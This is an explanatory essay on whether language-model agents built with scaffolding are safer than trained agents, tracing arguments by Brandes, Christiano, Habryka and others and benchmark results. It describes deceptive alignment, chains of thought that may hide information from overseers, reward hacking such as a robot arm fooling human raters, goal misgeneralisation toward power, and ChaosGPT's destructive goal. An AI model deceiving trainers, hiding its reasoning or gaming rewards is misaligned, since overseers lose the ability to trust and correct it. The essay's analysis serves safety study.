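# The Argument That Advancing Language-Model Agents Is Good for AI Safety

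## Language-model agents and the case for building them early

A language-model agent is a software system that calls a language model repeatedly to pursue a goal, using tools, memory and plans. These agents drew wide attention in the spring of 2023, when hobbyists and university researchers showed that a modest amount of code around an existing chatbot model could make it work through a task in many steps. Within months, several writers argued that these agents are easier to understand and direct than the other powerful AI systems people might build. Some concluded that improving the agents early would make humans less likely to lose control of AI.

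### Prediction, reward and scaffolding

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that developers train to predict how text continues. A user supplies some text, called the prompt, and the model generates a likely continuation one word or part of a word at a time. Because the training text covers a large share of what people have written, predicting it well takes a lot of knowledge and something that works like reasoning.

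A language model on its own has two handicaps on long tasks. It keeps nothing from one call to the next except what is put back into its prompt, and the context window limits the prompt's length. It also does only a limited amount of computation for each word, so it does better on hard problems if it writes out intermediate steps before it answers or acts. Researchers call this text its chain of thought.

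Reinforcement learning trains a system on a reward instead of on human text. The developer lets the system try things, scores the results, and adjusts it so that behaviour earning a higher reward becomes more common. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go this way, by playing to win. Brandes (2023), in *Language Models are a Potentially Safe Path to Human-Level AGI*, contrasts AlphaZero, which is not limited by human skill, with a program that learns to predict human moves and ends up weaker. By 2023 developers were already combining the two methods, using some reinforcement learning, with human ratings as the reward, to turn text predictors into polite chatbots.

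Scaffolding is the ordinary software around a model that splits tasks, stores memories, runs tools and decides what the model sees next. It makes up for both handicaps by saving text to a file, bringing the useful parts back later, and spreading a hard problem over hundreds of calls to the model. A scaffolded agent gets its ability to act mostly from this software, and its model was not trained to act. A trained agent gets that ability largely from reinforcement learning on long tasks, though it may also have scaffolding. The writers of 2023 had scaffolded agents in mind, and much of what they hoped for depends on agents being of that kind.

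### A town of twenty-five agents

Several of them used a video game as their example. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) built a small town called Smallville, in the style of The Sims, and filled it with twenty-five characters, each an agent running on gpt-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT. A character starts as one paragraph of English. John Lin, for instance, runs the pharmacy, loves to help people, lives with Mei and their son Eddy, and likes to discuss local politics with a colleague. The software splits the paragraph at its semicolons and stores each phrase as one of John's first memories. After that, every character runs through the same cycle.

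At each time step, the game server sends a character's agent plain sentences describing what the character can see, such as "Isabella Rodriguez is setting out the pastries" or "The refrigerator is empty." The software adds these observations to the memory stream, a running list that records each entry's text, when it was created and when it was last retrieved.

After a day or so the list is far too long for the prompt, so the scaffolding has to choose. It gives every memory a score, which in the version that Park and colleagues ran is a plain sum:

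score = recency + importance + relevance

The recency score is multiplied by 0.995 for each game hour since the memory was last retrieved, so a memory not retrieved for a day keeps about 89% of its score. The language model rates importance from 1 (brushing teeth) to 10 (a break-up). It gave cleaning the room a 2 and asking one's crush out on a date an 8. The software calculates relevance by turning the memory and the current situation into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measuring how closely the two point in the same direction. It rescales all three scores to run from 0 to 1, adds them up, and puts the top-scoring memories that fit into the prompt.

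Agents generalise poorly from raw observations alone. When the researchers asked which acquaintance Klaus Mueller, a student, would choose to spend an hour with, an agent working only from observations picked Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour whom Klaus met often but only in passing. Park and colleagues addressed this with a step they call reflection. Whenever the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a game day, the scaffolding gives the model the latest hundred memories and asks what three big questions they could answer. It then retrieves memories relevant to those questions and asks for five insights, each with the numbers of the entries that support it. One insight, supported by entries 1, 2, 8 and 15, was that Klaus is dedicated to research on gentrification. The scaffolding stores each insight in the memory stream with pointers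 to its evidence, and later reflections can build on it. With reflection, the agent chose Maria, who shares Klaus's interest in research.

The next component is planning, which is needed because the model repeated actions when it chose them one moment at a time. It had Klaus eat lunch at noon, again at 12:30, and again at 1:00. The scaffolding therefore has the model outline the whole day in five to eight chunks, using a summary of the character and of the day before. The model then breaks the chunks into hours, and the hours into pieces of five to fifteen minutes. The scaffolding stores the plan in the memory stream too.

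As the character acts, the model receives new observations at each tick and chooses whether to continue the plan or react. If a user changes the state of Isabella's stove to "burning", the model's next output has her turn it off and make breakfast again. The model gives its choice as a sentence, further model calls determine which room the sentence implies, and ordinary video-game path-finding code moves the character there.

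The main demonstration was a Valentine's Day party. The researchers gave the Isabella agent the intention of holding it at the café from five to seven and gave the Maria agent a crush on Klaus, but scripted nothing else. Over two game days, Isabella invited friends and customers and got Maria to help decorate, and Maria invited Klaus. When the party began, five characters turned up.

One hundred people then ranked the characters' interview answers for believability, comparing the full system with versions that lacked some or all of the memory types, and with answers written by human crowdworkers. Memory, reflection and planning each made the answers more believable. This is good evidence that scaffolding can add a lot to a fixed model, at least in believability, but believability in a game is very different from competence at real work, and even more different from safety. The agents also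 had characteristic faults, such as failing to retrieve the right memory or embellishing one they had. Park and colleagues make clear that they use words such as "plan" and "remember" as shorthand, as one might when describing an animated Disney character.

The design is relevant to the safety argument because the character's goals, memories, reasons and schedule are all English sentences in a file that anyone can open and change. A user could redirect a character by typing an instruction as its "inner voice". When a user told the John Lin agent to run against Sam in the town election, it did so.

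The best-known example outside universities was Auto-GPT, a free program released at the end of March 2023. The user types in a goal, and the program has GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, split it into subtasks, put them in order, work on them using other software such as web search, and judge when each is good enough. A similar program, BabyAGI, took about three days to build, and GPT-4 wrote its code. Neither worked very well, but both got a lot of attention because it was strange to watch a program fill the screen with its reasoning about how to reach a goal.

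### Who made the argument, and when

Paul Christiano, who helped invent training AI from human feedback and founded the Alignment Research Center, sketched something very close to a language-model agent in early 2015, before such programs existed. In 2016 he proposed that models trained this way should solve harder problems by writing out chains of thought and breaking tasks into parts. He hoped to start with systems weaker than people, which people can check, and build up in small, readable steps to trustworthy systems stronger than people.

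*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) also makes part of this argument, though it uses "language agent" to mean AI that acts only by producing language. It argues that such a system is arguably safer than one that acts physically on a person's behalf, because it can do less direct damage, and that people would find its explanations easier to follow than a robot's. It adds two cautions that still hold. The explanations are useful only if the system has an incentive to make them true, and its underlying neural network is probably as hard to interpret as any other.

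In April 2023, when Auto-GPT was a few weeks old, two people outside the big laboratories set out the modern version of this argument. One of them, Brandes, wrote just after an open letter called for a pause on training anything stronger than GPT-4. Brandes thought that chaining calls to existing models might get close to human level without a stronger one, and that people who believed this might be readier to accept the pause. Later readers tended to forget Brandes's condition that builders use only models trained purely to predict text, and not start training them on tasks that require planning ahead or that reward long-term consequences. Brandes called such training particularly dangerous.

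Seth Herd, a cognitive neuroscientist, published *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* in the same month. (LLM stands for large language model, and alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.) The post gives ten reasons, some hopeful and some alarming. These agents take goals and reason in English, which might make important parts of alignment much easier than researchers had feared. They are also "terrible news for capabilities", because anyone can build one. Someone had already made ChaosGPT, a copy of Auto-GPT with the goal of destroying humanity. It wasn't capable enough to get far, but Herd expected every improvement in models and scaffolding to make such agents smarter. Looking back later, Herd was unsure whether agents had changed alignment work much and found that they had progressed more slowly than expected, but still thought they were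 likely to be the first AI systems that are both transformative and dangerous.

The argument got its fullest and most confident form from two philosophers, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). They were fellows at the Center for AI Safety and wrote the paper for a contest in which the funder Open Philanthropy invited arguments about AI risk. Smallville is their main example. They read its files as beliefs, desires and plans, so that one can explain what an agent does in the way one explains what a neighbour does. (Nothing in their case requires that the agents really have beliefs. It is enough that they behave as though they did.)

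Christiano returned to the subject in July 2023 with *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. ARC Evals, the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team and the forerunner of METR, was measuring how capable agents had become. Some people who worried about AI thought that publishing such measurements would only speed up its development, and the team asked Christiano to write down why he disagreed.

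### The five premises

These writers differ in emphasis, and none of them lays the argument out in exactly this form, but what they share fits into five steps:

1. Agents can become powerful through scaffolding, with weaker models inside than a single system of the same ability would need.
2. People can direct such agents in plain language.
3. People can read the agents' plans.
4. Because of this, building powerful AI as language-model agents lowers the risk of a loss-of-control catastrophe, meaning the permanent disempowerment of humanity by AI systems that no human directs.
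5. The gain in safety is worth more than the cost of speeding AI up.

The argument depends on the claim about scaffolding more than it seems to. If that claim is false, the points about plain language and readable plans may still be true, but only of systems too weak to matter. Brandes supported the claim by observing that GPT-4 seemed able to perform any mental act a person can do in an instant, so perhaps human-level work only required letting the model talk to itself for long enough. Brandes added that anyone can write scripts around a leading model, while only a few companies can afford to train one. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that if a language model that also handles images can lead to artificial general intelligence (AI that can make and carry out complex long-term plans towards a wide range of goals), then an agent containing that model can too. The agent would need better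 means of acting, enough memory, and a model that reasons well enough, and they saw no obstacle in principle to any of these. But this doesn't show that the scaffolding would be what makes the agent capable. The argument needs that to be true, and Christiano's first critics focused on this gap.

The claims about plain language and about readable plans are separate, although the 2023 writers usually make them together. A system might take orders in English but do its real reasoning where nobody can see it. Another might reason in full view towards a goal its makers specified badly. Smallville has both properties because of how its builders designed it, and whether later agents keep them depends on how people build those agents.

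The argument is that language-model agents lower risk by making misdirected goals rarer and dangerous plans easier to catch. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give large numerical estimates of this effect. They limit their claim to accidents, setting aside catastrophes that someone deliberately uses AI to cause. ChaosGPT illustrates that second risk, since an agent that obeys plain-English instructions obeys them from anyone.

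Someone who accepts the other four claims, including every safety advantage of agents, could still reject the argument over its claim about harms and benefits. Better agents make AI more useful, which draws in money and talent and may bring dangerous systems closer. Christiano's reply relies on the idea of an overhang, in which capability already exists but goes unused, so a small further advance causes a large jump. He argues that if people neglect agents now, someone will later make up the difference quickly and at a worse moment.

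### Three conclusions of different strength

People who cite this literature often conflate three conclusions one might draw from it. The weakest is that language-model agents are safer than the alternatives. A stronger one is that it is acceptable for researchers to share what they learn about agents, even if this helps others build better ones. The strongest is that people worried about AI should help advance agents.

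All four parties accept some version of the claim that language-model agents are safer, but they compare them with different alternatives. Brandes mainly compares them with open-ended reinforcement learning, in which a system finds its own way to a high score without human examples to follow. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also compare them with reinforcement-learning agents, and with systems such as DeepMind's Gato, a single network that handles text, images and games and leaves no record of beliefs or plans to inspect. An agent that keeps its plans in an English file has a clear advantage over these alternatives.

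The safety advantage of agents is less clear when they are compared with larger language models. Christiano compares two ways to reach the same level of capability, using either a bigger model that does more inside one opaque network or a smaller model with more scaffolding. The second looks safer because he worries about models that appear to share their trainers' aims while pursuing others, and this kind of deception becomes less likely as the network gets simpler. But the advantage holds only if builders use the smaller model, and a company that wants the most capable product is free to put its largest model inside the best scaffolding and has a strong reason to do so. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini recognize this problem and suggest that the safest path may be to improve an agent's memory and its means of acting while leaving the model at about the level of GPT-4, though developers would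 have to follow that advice for it to help.

They allow that AI that only answers questions and never acts may be even safer than language-model agents, though they worry that such systems could unexpectedly develop goal-directed behaviour.

The conclusion about sharing is mainly Christiano's, and he gave two arguments for it. The first relies on the premises above. If better agents are roughly neutral for safety, or good, then accidentally helping people build them does little harm. The second applies whether or not agents are safe. Laboratories that underestimate their own systems take too few precautions, and governments respond to AI largely according to what they think it can do, so accurate information is worth having even if sharing it causes some acceleration. Christiano offered what he called a wild guess that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities are five to ten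 times greater than the harm from acceleration, even without any special focus on agents. A reader can therefore reject the case for agents and still agree with him about publishing test results, including the details of agent design that are hard to separate from them.

ARC Evals took a similar but more cautious position. It held back some material when it described its tests of GPT-4 and Anthropic's model Claude, although its best guess was that publishing more would have reduced risk. It cited Christiano's essay for the reasoning behind that guess and described itself as sympathetic "albeit with weaker confidence", though staff opinions varied.

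People who say that advancing agents is good for safety usually mean that we should push agents forward, but few defend that position wholeheartedly. Brandes comes nearest, asking people concerned about AI to support the chaining of language models, "or at least not oppose" it. Brandes calls this the least dangerous road to human-level AI then available and suggests that perhaps one should actively aim for it. Part of the reasoning is that only an international ban could stop people from chaining models, whereas a small group of companies could agree not to train bigger ones. Herd did not recommend advancing agents, and expected that the world would need very strong global monitoring to guard against hostile ones.

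Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are harder to place because their paper gives two answers. In the body, they call for prioritizing research into the capabilities of language agents and describe investing in their development as an especially effective way to reduce the risk. In the conclusion, they say they are not recommending that anyone improve agents' capabilities, only that those already investing in AI that acts should invest in this kind. It is fair to hold them to this later, more careful statement, but their next sentence goes beyond it by asking that every additional investment in AI capabilities go to language agents rather than to plain language models or reinforcement learning. Moving money from models that only answer questions to agents that act would increase investment in agents. Whether that shift makes anyone safer depends on how likely plain models are to turn into agents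 on their own.

Christiano, whom people cite most often for the strong conclusion, did not draw it himself. He was ambivalent about the net effect of improving agents, though he tentatively guessed it was positive. He worried that better agents would attract investment and so leave less time to react to risks. He was hesitant about deliberately speeding up agents to improve safety, and said he would strongly discourage people from making it their project. Part of his objection was that people whose job is to make AI more capable were already looking for the same improvements and would use them as they found them, so a safety researcher who joined in would add very little.

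## Whether an agent's ability comes from scaffolding or from training

Christiano would not recommend advancing language-model agents, but he wrote that, at a fixed level of capability, people are safer the more they rely on such agents rather than on larger language models. The fixed level matters because adding scaffolding to the best available model makes a more capable system, and perhaps a more dangerous one.

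### Christiano's reasons

Christiano worried about what researchers call deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training to keep its trainers from changing its real goal. He tied the danger to the complexity of whatever developers optimise end to end, that is, adjust as a whole to improve a final score without deciding how the parts inside should work. If a person instead designs the interfaces, so that one call to a model writes a plan in English and another carries out a step of it, each trained piece can be smaller and has less room for a hidden plan.

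Splitting a complicated job into parts that people understand also makes it easier to tell what the whole system is doing and gives people more places to step in. Christiano added that a program like Auto-GPT takes steps that a person would rate highly, so human ideas of what is acceptable shape every step. Nobody has to reduce the goal to a measurable score, which would invite reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend).

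He applied all this only to agents that people assemble from readable parts. He thought that learning more about scaffolding would help people who build agents that way, but would be of marginal use to anyone training a system end to end. For end-to-end systems he expected the "bitter lesson" to hold. This is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's name for a pattern over seventy years of AI research, in which methods that build in human knowledge help for a while and are then outperformed by general methods that use more computation. But handwritten scaffolding is also built-in human knowledge, so one might expect general methods to outperform it eventually too.

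### Where the agency comes from

When GPT-4 was new, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt framed the question in a way that is easier to check. A model that only predicts text isn't much of an agent, so he asked where the agency comes from when somebody makes an agent out of one.

An agent's ability to pursue goals might come from the training text, if the model is imitating a person or character who pursues goals. Cotton-Barratt thought this was mostly a side issue. The ability might also come from the scaffolding, when a prompt states a goal and asks for a plan, and ordinary code turns the plan into further prompts. Or it might come from fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model for some kind of task. Being good at pursuing goals helps with most tasks, so a developer who keeps whichever version scores best may select for it without meaning to.

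He found agency from scaffolding promising, because the goal and all the sub-goals are written in text that people can read and rewrite. Agency from fine-tuning seemed scary to him, because by default nobody would understand the agent's goals. A mixture could be nearly as bad. If the top-level drive comes from fine-tuning, the system may have an incentive to misrepresent its thoughts, so a readable scaffold would offer little reassurance.

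He advised fine-tuning models to be helpful and truthful in small, local ways, but not to succeed at large real-world tasks. He gave a similar warning about scaffolding. If developers automatically try a great many scaffolds on one fixed set of tasks and keep the best, they may select for aims that never appear in the messages the system writes to itself. He expected the strongest agents to combine fine-tuning, which he compared to training on the job, with scaffolding, which he compared to good management. He hoped for a norm against the dangerous kind of fine-tuning, which might be politically achievable because scaffolding was a pretty good substitute.

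### Habryka's objection

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubted in the comments under Christiano's essay that the field would go this way. He thought Christiano's description didn't fit the agents of 2023. He said that splitting a task into parts that people understand improved performance on almost nothing, and that Auto-GPT did not work. He also said that training on human ratings had already given chat models a messy mixture of objectives, including flattery. In his view, this training favoured short answers, which pushed more of the planning inside the network, where nobody could see it.

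Habryka expected developers to go further in that direction and to train agents on complicated, game-like environments to teach them long-term planning. His best guess was that more end-to-end training of this kind was the fastest way to better agents, and that it would produce nothing particularly easy to audit or align. The results would still be language-model agents, since they would contain a language model, but they would have none of the properties Christiano was counting on. Habryka considered this among the worst ways AI could develop for alignment, and suggested that Christiano make clear he favoured only one specific technology, not agents in general.

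Christiano revised the essay to make clearer that he meant scaffolding, but he disagreed about the forecast and offered to bet. He expected a widening gap between what a model can do in a snap judgement, with a chain of thought, and with tools. He guessed that end-to-end optimisation would make at most a marginal difference to how well agents worked, probably smaller than the difference training on human ratings had made. He gave a 50% chance that a stricter kind of task-splitting, in which each sub-process sees only its own piece of the problem, would obviously help by about as much as chain of thought does. He also predicted that models trained end to end on results would keep using the same tools people use and reasoning steps that at least look comprehensible.

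Habryka's best guess was that there would be more end-to-end optimisation and that it would make a big difference. He also expected chains of thought to become less faithful as models improved, but how far anyone can trust the text is a separate dispute.

### Voyager

Habryka knew of no natural task where splitting the work among sub-processes beat just writing a good prompt, and he asked for examples. Another commenter suggested a program that plays Minecraft, a game where players gather materials to make increasingly better tools.

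*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 only through prompts, without fine-tuning it for the game. The scaffolding prompts GPT-4 to propose the next task based on the character's inventory and progress, then to write a short program for it. The scaffolding runs the program, sends any error messages and feedback from the game back to GPT-4, and uses a separate GPT-4 call to judge whether the task succeeded and, if not, suggest what to change. After four failed rounds, it moves on to another task. It saves working programs in a skill library so that later programs can reuse them.

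Voyager collected 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the earlier agent designs, including Auto-GPT, that Wang and colleagues adapted to Minecraft. It was the only agent to reach diamond tools, though it did so in one of three runs.

They then took the system apart, removing or replacing one component at a time:

- With tasks in random order, in place of the ones GPT-4 proposed, the number of items fell by 93%.
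- Without the call that checks whether a task succeeded, it fell by 73%.
- Without the skill library, progress levelled off in the later stages.
- With GPT-3.5 writing the code, the scaffolding stayed the same but the model was weaker. GPT-4 found 5.7 times as many items, so this swap amounts to a fall of about 82%.

The library also helped outside Voyager. Auto-GPT failed every attempt at four new tasks without the library, but succeeded at least once on three of them when it was added.

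This is a good answer to Habryka's challenge, because the surrounding software made a very large difference with the model fixed. But the last item on the list supports him, since changing the model hurt performance more than removing the checker did, and Wang and colleagues wrote that Voyager needed GPT-4's leap in coding ability. The game also suited scaffolding fairly well, because Voyager received its surroundings as text and acted through ready-made commands, so it never had to see the screen or work a controller.

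The commenter who brought up Voyager agreed that end-to-end training could produce a better agent. But training is expensive, and the commenter expected that for many tasks somebody would hack together a passable scaffold before anyone paid for the training. Habryka wondered whether this was only because outsiders could write scaffolding around GPT-4 but could not train it. If OpenAI wanted to solve the same problem, he thought, it would probably do a lot of reinforcement learning and add a little scaffolding that didn't matter much.

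### Rewarding the step or the result

Christiano's concern was what the reward depended on, not reinforcement learning as such. He explained this in the same comments to a reader who thought it safer to avoid reinforcement learning altogether.

Outcome-based reward depends on an action's results, while process-based reward depends on an overseer's judgement of the action itself. Suppose an agent has to repair a faulty program. Under outcome-based reward, the developer runs the agent's change and rewards the agent if the program passes its tests. Under process-based reward, an overseer reads the proposed change before anyone runs it, perhaps along with the agent's justification or a debate about it, and scores how good a step it looks. If the agent proposes a strange change that no engineer would approve but that happens to pass the tests, outcome-based training makes such proposals more common,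 while process-based training makes them rarer.

This is why Christiano thought process-based reward had roughly the same risks as imitation learning, which trains a system to copy what people do. Neither method favours a plan for effects that nobody foresaw or would endorse, so training does not push the model towards plans that rely on such effects.

He wanted process-based reward because he doubted that imitation would be competitive. In his scheme, a model would work slowly, using chain of thought and splitting up tasks, and would then be trained to produce the same results directly, which is called distillation. He thought distilling by pure imitation would hurt performance and create odd side effects. He estimated that process-based reward would cut the probability of the whole approach being hopelessly uncompetitive by perhaps 30%. Even then, he saw a good chance that developers would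 need new techniques or some careful use of outcomes, and he said he would quickly change his mind if process-based training turned out to make deceptive alignment more likely at a given level of capability.

Readers raised two objections to this. If the overseer discusses a proposal with a large group before scoring it, the agent's proposal can influence that discussion, and the reward depends on how it goes. If the overseer is another language model, training may find proposals that fool it. These objections make process-based reward look somewhat worse than imitation, but not as bad as rewarding results directly, which is the kind of training Habryka was predicting.

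### Reinforcement learning moves into the core

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a reasoning model, which is a language model trained to reason well in a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI reported training it with reinforcement learning. A successor, o3, followed in December. That month Brandes, whose case for language models had always depended on developers not training them this way, published a short reassessment called *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*.

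Brandes had reasoned that a pure text predictor never learns to plan ahead and so has no reason to lie strategically, and that the same is true of each predictor in a chain. Brandes accepted some reinforcement learning to make a model polite or helpful, as long as it added little capability.

"Put RL into the core training algorithm and everything changes," Brandes wrote. With RL, training directly rewards planning ahead. Because the reward depends on the final answer, the chain of thought may stop representing the model's real reasoning, and might even carry information in a form that only looks like ordinary logic. Human ability is no longer a natural stopping point, since the model is learning to solve problems rather than to sound like people. Brandes still thought that pure language models, and systems chaining them together, were relatively safe, but conceded having perhaps been too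 optimistic about how much effort the industry would put into improving systems without improving the models inside them.

Brandes had only scattered reports and OpenAI's disclosures about o1 to go on. Companies still keep most of their methods private, but there is now little doubt about the general direction. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) surveys the engineering of agents and describes a recent phase in which developers increasingly train planning, tool use, checking and error recovery into the model itself by having it practise in interactive environments. Agents still use scaffolding, but more of their behaviour now comes from the model, which is close to what Habryka described in 2023.

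### How much scaffolding adds to a fixed model

Programming is the best place to measure this, because many teams have run the same models in different scaffolds on the same tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems that users reported in public Python projects. The agent writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether it works. The scores that Guo and colleagues collected make it possible to compare the worst and best scaffolds for each of four of Anthropic's Claude models, in order of release.

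| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 53.6% | 20.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.7% | 10.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.7% | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 80.9% | 4.1 |

Scaffolding made a large difference for the oldest of these models. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a gap for it similar to the survey's, 33% with little effort to draw out its abilities against 62.2% with a lot. But each later model in its worst scaffold roughly matched or beat the previous model in its best. In the last three rows, the worst scaffold was mini-SWE-agent, about a hundred lines of code that leave nearly every decision to the model. On this evidence, excellent scaffolding helped about as much as waiting for the next model on the list.

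The shrinking difference is weak evidence that skills are moving from the scaffolding into the model. It fits that explanation because a model that has learned to search a codebase and test its own changes needs less software to make it do so. But teams used different settings, the highest scores in the last three rows come from the company's own private scaffold, and scores near the top of a test have less room to differ.

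With the scaffold held fixed as mini-SWE-agent, scores rose from 52.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 82.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Most of this thirty-point gain came from the models, and very little from agent design. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because new models also come with more data, more computation and better text prediction, and nobody outside the companies can tell how much each contributed. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had suggested leaving the model at about GPT-4's level and improving everything around it. The closest test is GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model from the same line, which scored 38.8% with the best scaffold the survey lists.

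Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, studied a wider sample of entries from the same benchmark's public leaderboard, dating from 2023 to 2025. When a model appeared in more than one scaffold, its best and worst scores typically differed by 15.6 points, and by 29.8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Liu and colleagues also fitted a formula in which each score is the sum of a scaffold effect and a model effect. The scaffold effects spanned 37.6 points and the model effects 47.9, so the two were comparable in size. They warn against treating these effects as causal, because a team with a better scaffold may also have worked harder on everything else. Even repeat entries with the same scaffold and model typically differed by 5.4 points.

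*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, October 2026) made a more controlled comparison, running three models in three scaffolds on 642 harder programming tasks. One scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line, and the other two add special tools for reading, searching and editing files. The choice of scaffold changed the scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 by less than two points each, and that of the weaker Inkling by 7.5 points. Across all the runs, the task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7%, and the scaffold 0.3%. The scaffold had more effect on how much text the models processed, and Kimi K3 processed twice as much per solved task in one scaffold as in another.

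That test is now too easy to show whether scaffolding still matters. Opus 5 solves 99.4% of its tasks, and most of the combinations in the experiment scored above 95%. On tests with more room for improvement, the choice of scaffold still matters, even for recent models. Guo and colleagues looked at Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents do jobs through a command line. Among the twenty models with results in at least three scaffolds, they found a median gap of 13.6 points between a model's best and worst scores. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own product, and 76.4% in a scaffold called Meta-Harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Code did better on the earlier version of SWE-Bench Pro, where Opus 4.5 scored 55.4% in it and 45.9% in a standard scaffold. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who used a leaderboard covering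 several kinds of task, concluded that in some cases it makes nearly as much sense to ask which scaffold someone is running as which model.

Some of these gaps are partly due to chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the same model's score on fifteen retail tasks varied by up to 27 points between scaffolds, a difference of four tasks. Rerunning one combination of model and scaffold with nothing changed moved its score by 13 points. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds that a scaffold may change which tasks an agent solves without raising its overall score, and that the size of the scaffold's effect depends heavily on the benchmark.

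The essay *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the recent change in real-world capability came from scaffolds such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex rather than better models, and that METR, the evaluation group, misses this by testing every model in its own, probably inferior, scaffold. But METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) estimated how long a task Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 could complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, and neither product beat METR's default scaffolds, one of which is little more than a loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Claude Code may well make people more productive in ways that a test without a human in the loop would miss, but METR's result is hard to reconcile with the idea that it makes the agent itself much more capable.

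### Who was right

Habryka correctly predicted that developers would train agents on results in interactive environments, and the ability of the leading agents now lies mostly in the model. Christiano's guess that end-to-end optimisation would add at most a marginal amount looks wrong. Benchmark scores can't prove this, because they combine the effects of all improvements to a model, but it would be odd for the industry to have reorganised its training around a marginal gain. The reward Brandes described for the new reasoning models was also based on outcomes, a kind Christiano had considered more dangerous than the process-based alternative.

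Habryka was too dismissive of scaffolding. Voyager was already a counterexample, and the twenty-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best and worst scaffolds is a bigger one. He was closer to right about elaborate task-splitting. Guo and colleagues find that a scaffold's complexity does not predict how well it works, and there is nothing in these coding results like the large gain that Christiano gave even odds.

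Christiano was more accurate about how trained agents would look from the outside. They use the same command lines as engineers, in steps an engineer would recognise. In the experiment by Dan and colleagues, GLM-5.3 spent between 30% and 58% of its time testing, building and checking code, depending on the scaffold. An observer can follow what such an agent does, but it is harder to tell whether its written reasoning shows why.

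At a fixed level of capability, a smaller model with more scaffolding may well be safer than a bigger one that can do the same work. Nobody has refuted this claim, and none of these benchmarks could, because they measure success and not safety. The problem is the premise that agents would become powerful through scaffolding. Scaffolding can make up for roughly one step between models, so a cautious developer could stay a step behind and recover most of the difference through good design. But in the results Dan and colleagues report, the developers at the top have put their strong models inside their own scaffolds.

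Christiano's argument about deceptive alignment relied on people designing the interfaces, but optimisation now finds some of them. Meta-Harness, which gave Opus 4.6 its 76.4%, searches for scaffold configurations that score better, and Guo and colleagues describe a wider move towards scaffolds that computers edit and optimise. These scaffolds may still be text that people can read, but this is the kind of automated selection that Cotton-Barratt warned about.

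## Giving an agent its goal in plain language

The argument's second premise is that people can direct language-model agents by telling them what to do in ordinary English. This doesn't seem to depend on where an agent's ability comes from. A trained agent takes instructions in English just as a character in Smallville does, so the premise might still hold as the field moves away from scaffolded agents. Whether it does depends on how the agent turns a user's instructions into actions.

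### Bricks, boats and keys

The 2023 writers compared English instructions with an older way of giving a machine a goal. In reinforcement learning, the developer has to turn the goal into a reward function, a formula that scores what the system does. Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the formula and the goal, which lets the system score well without doing what the developer wanted. Reward hacking, which some researchers call specification gaming, is the behaviour that exploits the mismatch.

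Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini illustrate this with an experiment in which researchers tried to teach an agent to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones. They rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, because a stacked brick sits higher than one on the table. The agent learned to flip the red brick over, which raised the underside without stacking the brick.

The other main example is CoastRunners, a video game in which players race boats around a track. A player wins only after a long series of moves, and a system that learns by trial and error has trouble finding out which of them mattered. Developers therefore often add smaller rewards for useful steps along the way, a practice called reward shaping. In this case, the agent earned points for hitting targets along the course. It found a small lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets over and over, and did that instead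 of finishing the race.

Replacing the formula with a person doesn't solve the problem. In one experiment, human raters watched through a camera while an agent learned to grasp a ball. The agent learned to hover its arm between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be holding the ball.

Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is right. The system does well in training by pursuing something that coincides with the intended goal, and the difference shows up only when conditions change. In Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's example, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys in places with many chests and few keys, where it always made sense to pick up every key. When they moved the agent to a place with few chests and many keys, it kept collecting keys. Training had reinforced collecting keys along with opening chests, so the agent learned to pursue both.

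The same researchers trained another agent to find a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It tended to choose the gem. Its training had been consistent with seeking either the colour or the shape.

Hoarding keys is harmless, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use the example to illustrate a concern about power. Power helps with almost any goal, so an agent that cannot tell means from ends might come to pursue power for its own sake.

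### What an English sentence adds

For the Lego task, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would write "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos." The agent's language model turns this sentence into a plan. A model like GPT-4 has enough information about stacking to infer that a flipped brick on the table isn't on top of anything, so its plan doesn't include flipping. The height of the brick's underside doesn't affect the plan either, because nobody had to choose something to measure.

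The boat needed extra rewards because a trial-and-error learner has to have hints about which moves lead to winning. A model that already has the concept of a race can infer that winning requires following the course. The developer can write "Try to win the race" without rewarding the agent for hitting targets, so the agent has no reason to circle the lagoon.

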